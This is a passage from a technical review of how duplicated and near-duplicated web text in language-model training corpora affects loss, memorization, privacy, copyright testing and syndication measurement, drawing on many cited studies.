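| 2 to 5 | 28% | 17% |
| 6 to 100 | 21% | 7% |
| More than 100 | 0.2% | 0.07% |

About half of the text that passed the filter had at least one copy, compared with a quarter of the rest, so moderately copied text was more likely to pass. This may be partly because established sites keep good pages online for years and the crawler returns to them. Texts with more than 100 copies make up a tiny share of the distinct text in either group, but they can fill a large part of a corpus that has not been deduplicated.

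According to the K2 Team, smaller clusters are often successive versions of the same page, such as a staff list that changes from year to year. Clusters of 1,000 or more documents usually consist of disclaimers, terms and conditions, and similar templates.

The largest clusters elsewhere fit this description. OSCAR's most frequent document, with 1.79 million copies, is a help text from forum software that begins "In order to login you must be registered". Cookie notices and requests to enable JavaScript come next. RedPajama's most frequent document is an almost empty database entry for a plant name, repeated 213,922 times. The cluster of nearly a million copies in the DataComp-LM corpus comes from a page about whether a website is safe or a scam, apparently with the site's name missing. Lee and colleagues found one 61-word sentence, filler about "brilliant ideas" for a wedding, 61,036 times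 in C4.

None of these texts owes its copy count to editors who judged it worth reprinting. Developers who use copy counts as a sign of quality therefore have to treat extreme counts separately. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), which describes a corpus from the Portuguese web, gives more weight to documents from larger clusters but caps the weight for the very largest, which it treats as signs of spam or boilerplate. The cap could also apply to a widely syndicated story.

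### Repeat visits and republication

For any one text, simple arithmetic would separate repeat visits from copies elsewhere. Suppose a cluster contains m captures from u addresses on d domains. Its m − 1 surplus copies then consist of

(m − u) + (u − d) + (d − 1).

The first term counts repeat visits to the same address, the second counts extra addresses on the same domain, and the third counts copies on other domains. If a crawler has captured a story 40 times, at 12 addresses on 9 domains, then 28 of the 39 surplus copies are repeat visits, 3 are extra addresses and 8 are on other domains.

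No corpus described here has all three numbers, but some published counts set limits on them. Elazar and colleagues counted repeated addresses in OSCAR as well as repeated texts. Only about 6 million documents shared an address with another, and keeping one document per address would remove 3.4 million. Repeat visits therefore explain at most 2.4% of the 144.8 million surplus copies, and the rest are at other addresses. The rest can't all be counted as republication, because forum help pages and JavaScript notices appear at many addresses when sites run the same software.

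Repeat visits become far more important across many snapshots. Idahl and colleagues separated texts that recurred in different crawls from texts that recurred within one. Of the distinct web texts, 32% appeared in at least two crawls, and 44,859 appeared in all 26. In 31% of the cases where a text appeared in a crawl, that crawl had captured it more than once, either by fetching the same address again or by finding the text at another address. The average text had seven captures even though 68% of texts appeared in only one crawl, so the copies are concentrated in a minority of texts. Repeat visits also accounted for most of the English state-media articles that Li and colleagues collected from FineWeb.

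Comparing corpora gives some idea of how much text exists at more than one address. Idahl and colleagues found that 11.3% of their German web pages had a possible near-duplicate in the German part of FineWeb2, but only 6.2% had an identical address there. At least 5% of the pages therefore matched a text stored under a different address. Some of these matches will be false, because the researchers did not check each pair, and others will be the same page at a new address after a site changed its links.

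The closest thing to a count of syndication comes from news collected from a known set of publishers. In *From Zero to Hero*, Arakelyan, Avetisyan and colleagues (2026) collected 5.8 million articles from 19 Armenian news outlets. They stored the articles in a database rather than as whole pages, so menus and footers caused few matches. They removed exact duplicates and then near-duplicates, using FineWeb's 14 buckets of 8 hashes, which reduced the collection by 22.4%. The same procedure removed only 0.9% of a Russian collection from the same crawler.

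Arakelyan and colleagues conclude that the Armenian rate reflects how Armenian news works. The Russian result makes a software fault an unlikely explanation, but the two collections may also differ in the number and kind of outlets. Some of the 22.4% may not be republication. An outlet may have run two versions of its own story, and the software replaced every digit with a zero before matching, so two daily exchange-rate notices could count as copies. The figure also leaves out any reprints edited enough to fall below the matching threshold.

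A second program, run on the same Armenian articles, marked 23.5% for removal, which suggests that the total is fairly robust. The clusters are less robust. On a sample of 100,000 articles, the second program exactly reproduced only 72% of the original clusters. A stable total is therefore not enough for a researcher who wants to know how many outlets carried a particular story, because that count depends on correct clusters.

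None of these counts separates syndication from mirrors and scraper sites, and apparently no public figure does so for a whole pretraining corpus. Common Crawl publishes counts of the different addresses in its recent crawls, as Paris and colleagues note, but an address count cannot show that two sites carry the same text. Most developers delete the extra copies, which also removes the evidence of where each copy came from.

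A usable count would have to start before deduplication and keep the address and capture date of every copy. RefinedGAW does this for exact copies, though only for academic sites, and the software behind *Fine PT-PT Web* can label duplicates with their cluster and its size instead of deleting them. Researchers would then have to group domains by owner, to distinguish a newspaper chain sharing an article among its own titles from an unrelated site copying it. They would also need people to trace a random sample of clusters to their origins, as Metales and colleagues did for 150 pairs of news articles. Permission would be the hardest part to establish, because licensed and unauthorized copies can have identical text.

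## Training experiments on the cost of repeated text

Counting copies doesn't show whether they make a model worse, so researchers train similar models on text with different amounts of repetition and compare their loss. Loss is the average prediction error on text kept out of training, so lower is better. The error on each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, measured in nats. A loss of 2.0 nats corresponds to a typical probability of about 14%. Loss measures how well a model predicts text in general, while other experiments test whether it retains particular passages.

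### A few passes and a hundred repeats

Two older studies seem to disagree about how harmful repetition is. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic trained models on 100 billion tokens each, mostly from text that appeared only once. When 100 repeats of a small pool of text made up a tenth of the training tokens, an 800-million-parameter model did little better than a 340-million-parameter model trained without repeats. The models' ability to copy text suffered most. The test for this was a paragraph of *Harry Potter* repeated 11 times in a row, which a good model soon predicts easily. With only 3% of training tokens repeated, some models did as badly on this test as models a third of their size trained without repeats, although their overall loss was no worse than that of models 15% smaller.

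Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, repeated the whole corpus instead. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that made four passes over 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one that trained once on 178 billion distinct tokens. From about 400 training runs they derived a formula for what repeated text is worth. If a corpus has U distinct tokens, p passes over it are worth about

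U × [1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−(p−1)/15))]

tokens of fresh text. Four passes are worth 3.7 passes of new text, and 16 passes are worth 10.5. However many passes follow, the total never exceeds 16.

The two results are compatible because repeating a whole corpus leaves every text with the same share of training, while repeating a small pool gives a few texts a hundred times the weight of the others. Copying on the web is more like the second case, since most texts in a crawl have few copies and some have thousands.

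### The most damaging number of repeats

In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) measured the harm from repeating a small pool of text more exactly than earlier studies had. They trained models of six sizes, from 34 million to 344 million parameters, on a deduplicated version of the FineWeb-Edu corpus. The standard run used 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and they also trained most of the smaller models for between a quarter and four times that length.

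In every repeated run, 90% of the tokens came from documents that appeared once and 10% from a separate pool of repeated documents. The researchers varied only the size of that pool, and so how many times each document in it appeared. The 344-million-parameter model trained on 6.9 billion tokens, so its repeated share was about 690 million tokens. A pool of 69 million tokens would fill that share if repeated 10 times, as would a pool of 690,000 tokens repeated 1,000 times. The researchers scattered the copies at random through the training data. The held-out text, about 150 million tokens, shared no documents with the repeated or unrepeated training data.

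Loss was highest at an intermediate number of repeats. It peaked at about 1,400 repeats of a pool of some 50,000 tokens for the smallest model, and at about 155 repeats of a pool of 4.5 million tokens for the largest. At its peak, loss was 1.0% to 4.2% higher than in a clean run of the same size and length. Repeating a smaller pool more times, or a larger pool fewer times, generally raised loss less, though in some series of runs loss fell only slightly from its peak at high repeat counts.

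A few percent sounds minor, but lowering loss by a few percent takes a lot of computing. Chudnovsky and colleagues therefore converted the damage into compute-equivalent loss, the share of a run's computing that repetition in effect wasted. They fitted a curve to the six clean standard runs, giving the loss L that a clean run reaches with C arithmetic operations:

L(C) = 2.365 + 664,700 × C^(−0.317).

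For each repeated run, they found the compute C* at which this curve reaches the same loss. The compute-equivalent loss is 1 − C*/C, where C is the compute the run used. At the largest model's budget, the curve gives a clean loss of about 2.93. The worst repeated run had a loss of about 3.0, which a clean run would reach with 67% of the compute, so its compute-equivalent loss was 33%. For the smaller models, the worst case ranged from 19% to 26%.

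The repeated text must have made the model worse at predicting everything else, because the run lost a third of its computing. If the repeated tenth had only taught the model nothing, the loss would have been about a tenth.

The 33% is less certain than the existence of a peak. It depends on a curve with three adjustable numbers fitted to six points, and each combination of settings was run only once, so nobody knows how much the result would vary by chance. Chudnovsky and colleagues also treat the percentages as estimates and the peak as the robust finding.

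The effect on much larger models is also unclear. The fitted trend puts the most damaging repeat count at 2.31 × 10¹⁰ × N^(−0.96) for a model with N parameters. At around 60 billion parameters the formula gives a count of one, meaning no repetition, so it must fail below that size. Within the measured range, the trend suggests that larger models are most vulnerable to fewer repeats of a larger pool. The most damaging count for the largest model tested is not far above the hundred or so copies that can survive when a developer deduplicates each Common Crawl snapshot separately. But the experiment repeated every document in the pool the same number of times, while copy counts in a real corpus vary widely.

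### Fitting the pool at the expense of other text

Hernandez and colleagues offered some rough arithmetic to explain why a small pool can do so much damage. Suppose an 800-million-parameter model has a loss of 2.0 on ordinary text and a 400-million-parameter model has 2.2. If the larger model memorizes the repeated tenth completely, its loss there falls to zero. Suppose memorizing takes up so much of its capacity that it predicts all other text like the smaller model. Its average loss in training is then

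0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98,

slightly better than 2.0. Training reduces the average, so it can push a model toward this outcome even though the model becomes worse on new text.

Hernandez and colleagues hypothesized that a pool of repeated text does the most damage when the model can memorize it but needs much of its capacity to do so. In their explanation, a very large pool repeated a few times is too big to memorize, and each text appears too rarely. A tiny pool repeated thousands of times is easy to memorize but takes up little capacity. In support, they observed that the damage peaked at about the point where loss on the repeated text approached zero.

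Chudnovsky and colleagues showed that the same pattern can arise in linear regression, a far simpler method that predicts a number from a weighted sum of features. In their version, the number depends on many features but the method can use only m of them. The effect of the hidden features looks like noise. In r independent examples the noise partly cancels out, and the variance of its sum grows in proportion to r. In r copies of one example the noise is the same every time, so the variance grows with r². The expected error on new examples is proportional to

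1 + tr[(S + rD)⁻¹ (S + r²D) (S + rD)⁻¹],

where S and D are matrices that summarize the visible features of the single and the repeated examples, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

The r² in the middle causes the harm, because the method fits accidental features of the repeated examples as if many independent observations had confirmed them. With extreme repetition, the method fits the repeated examples almost exactly. If there are only a few of them, they use up only a few of the m degrees of freedom, and the rest can still fit the other data. In simulations, the error peaked at an intermediate pool size, and the peak moved to larger pools as m grew, much as it did in the language models. The peak can therefore occur without anything specific to language models, although the regression can't establish that they fail for the same reason.

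### Model size and training settings

The formula from Muennighoff and colleagues allows repeated text to become worthless but never harmful. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of models with up to a billion parameters and found that the formula predicted too low a loss after many passes. They add a penalty for overfitting, which means fitting the training text so closely that predictions on new text get worse. In its simplest form the penalty is

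P × R × N/U,

where R is the number of passes after the first, N the number of parameters, U the number of distinct tokens and P a constant found by experiment. Doubling the model or halving the distinct text doubles the penalty.

The constant P depends on how developers train the model. Weight decay is a setting that pulls a model's parameters toward zero, which makes it harder for the model to fit individual texts. Raising it from the usual 0.1 to 1.0 cut P by about 70%, but also made models worse when they trained on each text only once. Chudnovsky and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.01, a tenth of the usual value, so their models may have been unusually prone to overfitting, and the loss of a third of the computing might shrink under other settings. Nobody has repeated their experiment with stronger weight decay.

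Repetition can also help when the repeated text is what the developer cares about. In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, Sedova, Seto and colleagues at Apple (2026) mixed a scarce kind of text, such as German or mathematics, with fresh general text in more than 2,000 training runs. The best number of passes over the scarce text rose as high as 15 to 20. Larger models began to overfit sooner, but reached a lower loss before they did. Sedova and colleagues measured loss on the scarce text, while Chudnovsky and colleagues measured it on the whole corpus, so 20 passes may improve a model's German but make it worse at other kinds of text.

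In the same study, Sedova and colleagues found a risk in upsampling the best pages. Repeating only the top 1% of web documents, as ranked by a quality filter, worked less well than using a larger set of slightly lower-ranked ones. After 30 billion tokens, the loss on high-quality text was 2.80 for the top 1% and 2.33 for the larger set.

Small trial runs can mislead a developer about how much repetition is safe. Wang and Kanamori (2026), in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, repeated 100 million tokens of mathematical text, with general web text making up a fifth of the training. In a model with 50 million parameters, 16 passes gave a lower loss than eight. In a model with 520 million, eight passes gave the lower loss in all 12 paired comparisons, by about half a nat, and required half as much training. Four passes were worse than eight, so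 the best count lay between four and 16.

### Translations and other texts with the same meaning

All these experiments repeated identical text. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, asked whether a model also treats texts with the same meaning as copies. Their paper shares some authors with the one by Chudnovsky and colleagues and uses similar models and data, so the two are not fully independent.

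The researchers first compared gradients. The gradient for a text is the list of small parameter changes that would most quickly reduce the model's error on it. If two texts have gradients that point in nearly the same direction, training on one changes the model in much the same way as training on the other. They took 1,000 English documents and altered each in six ways: swapping characters, dropping words, capitalizing every other letter, and translating it separately into Chinese, French and German. They then compared each document's gradient with those of its altered versions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. They used pairs of unrelated English documents as a baseline.

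In weak models, a translation was often no closer to its original than an unrelated English document was, because the gradient mostly reflected the language and the letters. In stronger models, altered versions were consistently closer to the original than unrelated texts were. The similarity also grew during training, and larger models reached a given level in fewer steps. A translation is therefore more like a copy for a strong model than for a weak one, but it need not be equivalent to a copy, since its similarity to the original can be well above the baseline and still far below 1.

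Kazdan and colleagues then looked at how often texts with similar meanings occur. They computed embeddings for 190 million documents from the deduplicated FineWeb-Edu corpus, drew samples of 10,000 to 100 million, and measured how close each document was to its nearest neighbor in the sample. Up to about a million documents, the average distance shrank slowly and regularly as the sample grew. Above 10 million, it shrank much faster than that trend. In a corpus of 44 million machine-written documents, the faster decline began at about a tenth of that sample size, which suggests that synthetic text is less varied.

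Sampling explains some of this pattern. If a document has one close match among the 190 million, a sample of one million that includes the document has a 0.5% chance of also including the match, compared with 53% for a sample of 100 million. A small sample can therefore make a corpus look much more varied than it is. The neighbors may also include ordinary near-duplicates that the original deduplication missed, or separate reports of the same event.

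### Training from limited pools

Kazdan and colleagues lacked the resources to train models strong enough to treat paraphrases as copies, so they measured the effect on training with exact copies instead, which they describe as a worst case. They drew training text at random from pools of between 100,000 and 100 million documents, returning each document to the pool after use. The models again ranged from 34 million to 344 million parameters, and the comparison runs used almost no repeated text.

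Even the smallest pools did little harm to the small models, but the penalty grew with model size. A developer who extrapolated from small runs would therefore have predicted too low a loss for larger models. Part of the reason is that larger models trained for longer. If documents average 1,000 tokens, a 34-million-parameter model uses each document in the smallest pool about seven times, and a 344-million-parameter model uses it about 70 times.

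The researchers found that the number of repeats did not explain the full penalty, and attributed the rest to larger models' greater sensitivity to meaning. That explanation is doubtful here because the repeats were exact copies, and at any moment in training two exact copies have identical gradients in every model, weak or strong. A more likely cause is that larger models overfit faster, as Lovelace and colleagues measured. These runs therefore did not test how much paraphrases and translations harm a large model in training. A translation also gives a model practice in another language, which an exact copy does not.

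### The effective number of distinct texts

To describe how repetitive a corpus is, Kazdan and colleagues use a measure that ecologists apply to the diversity of species. If w₁, w₂ and so on are the shares of the corpus that belong to each distinct text, the effective number of distinct texts is

K = 1 / (w₁² + w₂² + …).

The sum in the denominator is the probability that two random draws produce the same text. K is the number of equally common texts that would give the same probability.

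Suppose a corpus has 1,000 documents, of which 100 are copies of one text and 900 are unique. The copied text has a share of 0.1, and each unique text has a share of 0.001. The sum of the squared shares is 0.01 + 900 × 0.000001 = 0.0109, so K, its reciprocal, is about 92. The corpus contains 901 distinct texts, but two random draws match as often as they would if it contained about 92 equally common texts. If the 100 copies were split evenly among ten texts, K would be about 526.

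K always falls as the same number of copies is concentrated on fewer texts. But the damage Chudnovsky and colleagues measured rose and then fell, so a lower K does not always mean a worse model.

In practice nobody knows the shares, so Kazdan and colleagues estimate K from embeddings. They take a sample of n documents, use the average similarity between nearest neighbors to estimate the fraction q that have a copy in the sample, and calculate K ≈ (n − 1) / −ln(1 − q). In the limited-pool runs, a formula using this estimate predicted loss with an average error of 0.90%, close to the 0.77% with the true pool size.

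But every document in those pools was equally likely to be drawn. The researchers warn that the approximation can fail when a few texts dominate, as they do in web crawls. In the example with 100 copies of one text, the approximation implies that 66% of the documents in a random sample of 101 have a copy in that sample, while the exact figure is 19%.

### Effective sample size

Under K, two texts are either the same or different. To allow for partial similarity, Kazdan and colleagues introduce ρ, the similarity between the gradients of two texts with the same meaning after subtracting what all gradients have in common. ρ is 0 if the model treats the texts as unrelated and 1 if it treats them as exact copies.

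Training averages gradients over many texts, and the accidental features of individual texts partly cancel out. With n independent texts, the variance of the average is σ²/n, where σ² is the variance for one text. If texts can share a meaning, each pair does so with probability 1/K and then adds a covariance of ρσ². Summing over all pairs gives a variance of

(σ²/n) × [1 + ρ(n − 1)/K].

A set of independent texts would have the same variance if its size were

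n / [1 + ρ(n − 1)/K],

which is the effective sample size. Take 1,000 texts drawn from a corpus in which K is 92. If ρ is 0.1, they count as about 479 independent texts. At 0.5 they count as 155, and at 1 as 84. As n grows, the effective sample size approaches K/ρ, so adding more text of the same kind eventually contributes almost nothing new.

If ρ rises with model ability, as the gradient comparison suggests, the same corpus can be more repetitive for a stronger model. A developer who chose a deduplication threshold by testing small models might then leave too many paraphrases in a large model's training data. The formula measures only how much independent information the texts provide, not whether a repeated meaning deserves its extra weight.

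### Loss and particular claims

Loss is also a poor guide to which claims a model will generate, because it averages over so many tokens. For example, a model might learn a false date from repeated copies, while the true date takes up only 20 of the 150 million tokens that Chudnovsky and colleagues held out. Even if the loss on each of those 20 tokens rose by 5 nats, a very large increase, the overall loss would rise by less than a millionth of a nat. By comparison, their worst run with repeated text had a loss about 0.08 nats higher than a clean run. A model could therefore generate a widely copied falsehood with high confidence and still score as well on these tests as a model that generates the true date.

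## Training experiments on memorization

Researchers who study memorization test whether a model has retained individual passages, such as a phone number or a news article, something that cannot be determined from loss. Their experiments showed that a model trained on fewer copies of a text is less likely to reproduce it, which gave developers a reason to deduplicate besides saving compute.

### Extraction and membership inference

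An extraction test checks whether a model outputs training text. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defined the standard version, in which the researcher gives the model the beginning of a training passage and always takes the most probable next token. The rest of the passage is extractable if the output matches it exactly. For example, if a training page reads "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes "My phone number is" with those digits, the number is extractable.

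Many studies count a passage as memorized only if the model reproduces 50 tokens of it, because a good model can guess short continuations. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, tested OLMo 2 32B, whose training data are public, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from that data and 5,000 from entries dated after it ended. With 10-token continuations, the model reproduced 7.5% of the training passages and about 1.8% of the later ones, which it could not have memorized. Predictable text could therefore account for about a quarter of the apparent memorization. With 50-token continuations, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%.

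Membership inference tests whether a text was in the training data without requiring the model to output it. The researcher scores the text, usually using the probability the model gives it, and often compares that probability with the one a second model gives. The usual measure of success is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen training text scores higher than a randomly chosen outside text. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Membership inference can detect much weaker traces than extraction can. If training raises a passage's probability from one in a trillion to one in a million, a test may detect the change, but the model will still almost never produce the passage.

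### How deduplication became a privacy measure

Lee and colleagues trained three models with 1.5 billion parameters: one on the original C4, one on a version deduplicated with MinHash, and one on a version deduplicated with a suffix array. Each model then generated 100,000 texts without a prompt. After one pass over the training data, 1.9% of the first model's output tokens belonged to 50-token passages copied from the corpus, compared with 0.19% for the MinHash model and 0.14% for the suffix array model.

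The researchers also prompted the models with the first 32 tokens of training documents. When the document had near-duplicates in C4, the model trained on the original corpus closely reproduced the continuation more than 40% of the time. The other two models did so less often but still copied more from these documents than from unique ones, which suggests that deduplication had missed some copies.

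Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, generated a million texts from the original model and a million from the one trained after suffix-array deduplication. The first set contained 1,427,212 distinct 400-character sequences from the training data, and the second contained 68,090, about a twentieth as many. They also found that other models generated a sequence with ten copies in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one with a single copy, rather than the ten times expected if output were proportional to copy count.

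The thousandfold difference probably overstates the effect of copying itself, because the texts compared differ in more than their number of copies. Widely copied sequences include menus and license notices, which are easy to predict. Carlini and colleagues found that Google's T5 models memorized sequences with 138 to 158 copies more often than sequences with 159 to 196, because most sequences in the first group were mainly blank space.

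Kandpal and colleagues also found that doubling a small model's passes over its corpus, which doubled its exposures to every text, made it reproduce training sequences about three times as often. Extra passes are not quite the same as extra copies, but the rise was still more than proportional. It was smaller than the eightfold rise that would follow if ten times the copies always meant 1,000 times the output.

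Deduplication did less to prevent membership inference. Kandpal and colleagues tried three tests on text the models had generated, and all three performed close to chance on sequences that occurred only once in the training data. Training on deduplicated text lowered the AUC of two tests, from 0.76 to 0.67 and from 0.86 to 0.68, but barely changed that of the third, which uses a second model for comparison (0.88 to 0.87). The model trained on deduplicated text reproduced much less of its training data, but an attacker using the third test could still recognize most of what it did reproduce.

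Developers still cite these benefits. The *K2-V2* report from 2025 gives a lower risk of memorization as one reason for its near-duplicate removal.

### No benefit above about a hundred copies

Carlini and colleagues measured how extraction grows with copy count in the GPT-Neo models, which were trained on the Pile. They sampled sequences with between two and 900 copies and prompted the models for the last 50 tokens of each. The extractable share rose roughly with the logarithm of the copy count, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. A tenfold increase in model size added 19 points. To check that the models were not just guessing well, the researchers gave the same prompts to a GPT-2 model trained on a different corpus. It completed about 6% of them, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%.

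They then tested Lee and colleagues' models, grouping sequences by how many times they appeared in C4 before deduplication. Among sequences that appeared fewer than 35 times, the model trained on the original corpus had memorized 3.6%, while the model trained after exact deduplication had memorized 1.2%. Deduplication reduced memorization of sequences that appeared up to about 100 times, but did not help with those that appeared more often.

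Carlini and colleagues suggest that any method fast enough for hundreds of gigabytes of text will miss some copies, partly because "copy" has several valid definitions. For example, the suffix-array method misses a 100-token copy with changes at tokens 34 and 67, because no matching run reaches 50 tokens. If a text with hundreds of exact copies also has hundreds of altered ones, many of the altered copies will remain in the data. This explanation works only if altered copies help a model memorize the original, which the study did not test.

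### The value of an altered copy

In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) measured this effect by planting text in training data. They used a language model to write 200 sequences of 100 tokens and chose at random which ones to plant. For each chosen sequence, they inserted the original and nine altered copies into one of 100 public-domain books. They then trained an existing model further, in one pass over the books, and used membership inference to measure how well it had retained the originals.

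They also repeated the training with different numbers of exact copies, which showed how many exact copies gave the same AUC as the ten versions. If that number is ν, each altered copy is worth

ρ = (ν − 1) / 9

exact copies. The formula subtracts 1 because one of the ten versions is the original. The researchers call ρ the exact duplicate equivalent. In one run, where each altered copy had 10 of its 100 tokens replaced, the ten versions together had the effect of 6.36 exact copies, so ρ was 5.36/9, or about 0.60.

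The experiment covered four small models: GPT-Neo 1.3B, Google's Gemma-2B, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Meta's Llama-3.2-1B. With 10% of tokens replaced, ρ averaged between 0.60 and 0.65, so two such copies contributed slightly more to memorization than one exact copy. With half the tokens replaced, ρ was still 0.13 to 0.19. Different membership tests and training settings gave similar values.

Altered copies also made extraction easier. The researchers gave the larger GPT-Neo 2.7B the first half of each sequence and measured how closely its continuation matched the original, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.11 after one exact copy, 0.20 after one exact copy plus nine with a tenth of their tokens replaced, and 0.34 after ten exact copies.

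The table shows how much different changes reduced the value of a copy for GPT-Neo 1.3B.

| Change to a 100-token sequence | Value in exact copies (ρ) |
|---|---|
| One random token inserted between blocks of 20 | 0.83 |
| 10 tokens replaced with words that fit the context | 0.65 |
| 10 tokens replaced with random words | 0.54 |
| 15 tokens replaced with random words | 0.43 |
| 50 tokens replaced with words that fit the context | 0.19 |
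| Paraphrase by GPT-4o | 0.34 |
| Paraphrase by Mistral 7B | 0.21 |
| Paraphrase by Llama 3 8B | 0.13 |

### Shared wording and shared meaning

These results suggest that memorization depends more on shared wording than on shared meaning. Choosing replacements that fit the context raised ρ by only 0.11, from 0.54 to 0.65. Replacing five more tokens, again with words that fit, lowered it by 0.13. A copy garbled by fifteen random replacements still increased memorization more than any of the paraphrases, which kept the meaning.

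Paraphrases that kept more of the original wording had higher ρ values. Those by GPT-4o shared an average of 29 four-token sequences with the original and had the highest ρ, followed by those by Mistral with 15 and Llama with 8. Meaning may still contribute a little, since copies with 25 random replacements had a lower ρ than the GPT-4o paraphrases (0.29 against 0.34) even though they shared more four-token sequences with the original (33 against 29).

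This need not conflict with the finding by Kazdan and colleagues that a text and its translation change a strong model in increasingly similar ways, because the two studies used different measures and baselines. Kazdan and colleagues compared gradients, the directions in which whole texts push the model's parameters, and judged similarity against pairs of unrelated documents. Shilov and colleagues measured whether the model gave a higher probability to one exact series of tokens, and judged the effect against that of an exact copy.

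A model can learn what a passage means without learning its exact wording. Suppose an English passage involves ten choices of wording, each with four equally good options. A model that has fully learned the content, but has not been trained on the passage, would give the author's version a probability of 1 in 4¹⁰, or about one in a million. A translation can teach the content but reveals little about those choices. An English copy with a tenth of its tokens changed still contains most of them.

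Model size may also explain part of the difference. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) estimated how much individual training passages affect a model's predictions. In a model with 810 million parameters, English passages had almost no influence on test texts translated into Korean and Turkish. The influence grew with model size, up to 52 billion parameters. Larger models may therefore gain more from paraphrases than the small ones in the planting experiment did. Shilov and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that they continued training finished models instead of starting from scratch. Researchers could repeat the measurement with open models such as *Hubble* (2025), which have one billion and eight billion parameters and fully public training data.

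### Near-copies in a deduplicated corpus

Shilov and colleagues searched SlimPajama, a corpus of 627 billion tokens, to find out how common altered copies are. Its makers had cut almost half of the text in RedPajama by removing documents with a Jaccard similarity above 0.8 to another document. This method doesn't remove passages that recur inside otherwise different documents, and more than 700,000 sequences of 100 tokens still occurred at least 1,000 times each.

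The researchers picked 100 sequences with about 1,000 exact copies each, scanned 5% of the corpus for similar text and scaled up the counts. On average, a sequence had 3,000 further near-copies within an edit distance of 10 tokens, and more than 20,000 within 50. Typical examples were software licenses with small formatting differences and Wikipedia articles on French communes that follow one template. Ordinary passages will have far fewer near-copies, since the researchers chose heavily copied ones.

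Removing only exact copies may leave much of the effect of duplication in place. When the researchers planted real near-copies from SlimPajama, those within an edit distance of 10 had a ρ of 0.708, meaning each had about 0.7 times the effect of an exact copy. At that rate, 3,000 near-copies have the effect of about 2,120 exact ones, so a text that also has 1,000 exact copies has a total equivalent to about 3,120. Deleting all but one of the exact copies lowers the total to about 2,125, or 68% of the original. This rough calculation assumes that a value measured with nine near-copies holds for thousands, which may not be true.

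The usual search for repeated 50-token passages does better, since many near-copies share a run of that length with the original. Shilov and colleagues estimate that it would still leave about 6,000 near-copies within an edit distance of 30 for each sequence. They put ρ above 0.3 at that range, so these near-copies are equivalent to at least 1,800 exact ones. The true number is probably lower, because the estimate counts only matches with the chosen sequence, and the search would also remove some near-copies that match each other.

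These counts make Carlini and colleagues' explanation more plausible, although the counts come from a different corpus. A text with many exact copies tends to have many altered ones too, and the altered copies have much of the same effect in training.

The edit-distance check in the *Beam Model Technical Report* would miss many such passages because it compares only whole documents that MinHash has already paired.

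### Privacy after deduplication

Deduplication best protects personal information that appears in several identical documents, because the model then sees it only once or a few times. It is less reliable for details that recur within different text. A phone number is much shorter than 50 tokens, so a suffix-array search removes its copies only where the text around them also repeats.

Deduplication also leaves at least one copy in the corpus, and Lee and colleagues warn that it is not enough for passwords or medical records, which should not be in training data at all. Models rarely reproduce text they have seen only once, but there may be exceptions. In *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025) tracked sequences that appeared only once while two models trained on deduplicated corpora. They excluded simple, repetitive text and any sequence that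 shared a run of 30 tokens with another training example. Most of the remaining sequences never appeared memorized. Some that the model could not reproduce at one stage of training came out nearly word for word later, without any further exposure. A developer who tests only the finished model could therefore miss text that further training would bring back.

Altered copies may explain some of these cases. The paper's examples include an automatic message from an Ubuntu help channel and a blog's disclaimer, both kinds of text that usually exist in many slightly different versions. A 30-token test would miss versions with frequent small changes.

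Deduplication is still necessary when a model is trained with differential privacy, which limits how much any single document can affect the model. Kandpal and colleagues point out that many copies of a document can together have a large effect even if each copy has a small one.

### Copyright and proof of training

For copyright, it matters how much of a protected work a model will output in practice. Cooper and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B on books from a collection in its training data, comparing each with a book by the same author published after training. They removed quotations of older text from the newer book, then counted a passage from the older book as memorized if the model gave it a higher probability than any remaining passage in the newer one. By this standard, the model had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* but almost nothing of the novel *Killer Instinct*. With 100,000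 attempts per passage, a user could expect to obtain only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word.

The study did not count copies, so it can't show whether *The Da Vinci Code* was easier to memorize because other pages quote it more often. If so, keeping a single copy of the book would not be enough, because deduplication would miss excerpts on other pages that are too short or too heavily edited to match.

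Syndication makes it hard for a publisher to prove that a model trained on its own copy of an article. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, took 200 news articles that had near-duplicates at other outlets. They trained versions of a 2.8-billion-parameter model on the near-duplicates but not on the articles themselves, then ran a membership test calibrated to wrongly flag 1% of articles absent from the training data. The test wrongly flagged 99.7% of the articles when it used a separate threshold for each one, and 61% when it used a single threshold for all of them.

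The researchers then removed near-duplicates with a Jaccard similarity of at least 0.8 and trained again. Less similar versions remained, and the error rate was still 92% to 99% at a setting meant to give 5% false alarms. When the researchers replaced the near-duplicates with paraphrases that shared almost no wording, the error rate fell to 10%, which supports the finding that wording matters more than meaning. In a separate experiment with several passes over the training text, paraphrases also left a clear trace.

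A positive result can therefore show that a model trained on some version of a story, but not which publisher's version it was. If a developer licenses an agency report from one newspaper and trains on that copy alone, the test may also be positive for the version in every other newspaper that ran the report.

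## Experiments on facts: identical copies, rewritten copies and old versions

A model can recite a sentence from its training data but fail to answer a question about it, or answer correctly without reproducing any training sentence. To study how copies affect the facts a model states, researchers add invented facts to training text, vary how often and in what form they appear, and then ask the model about them in new words.

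### Ten identical copies or ten paraphrases

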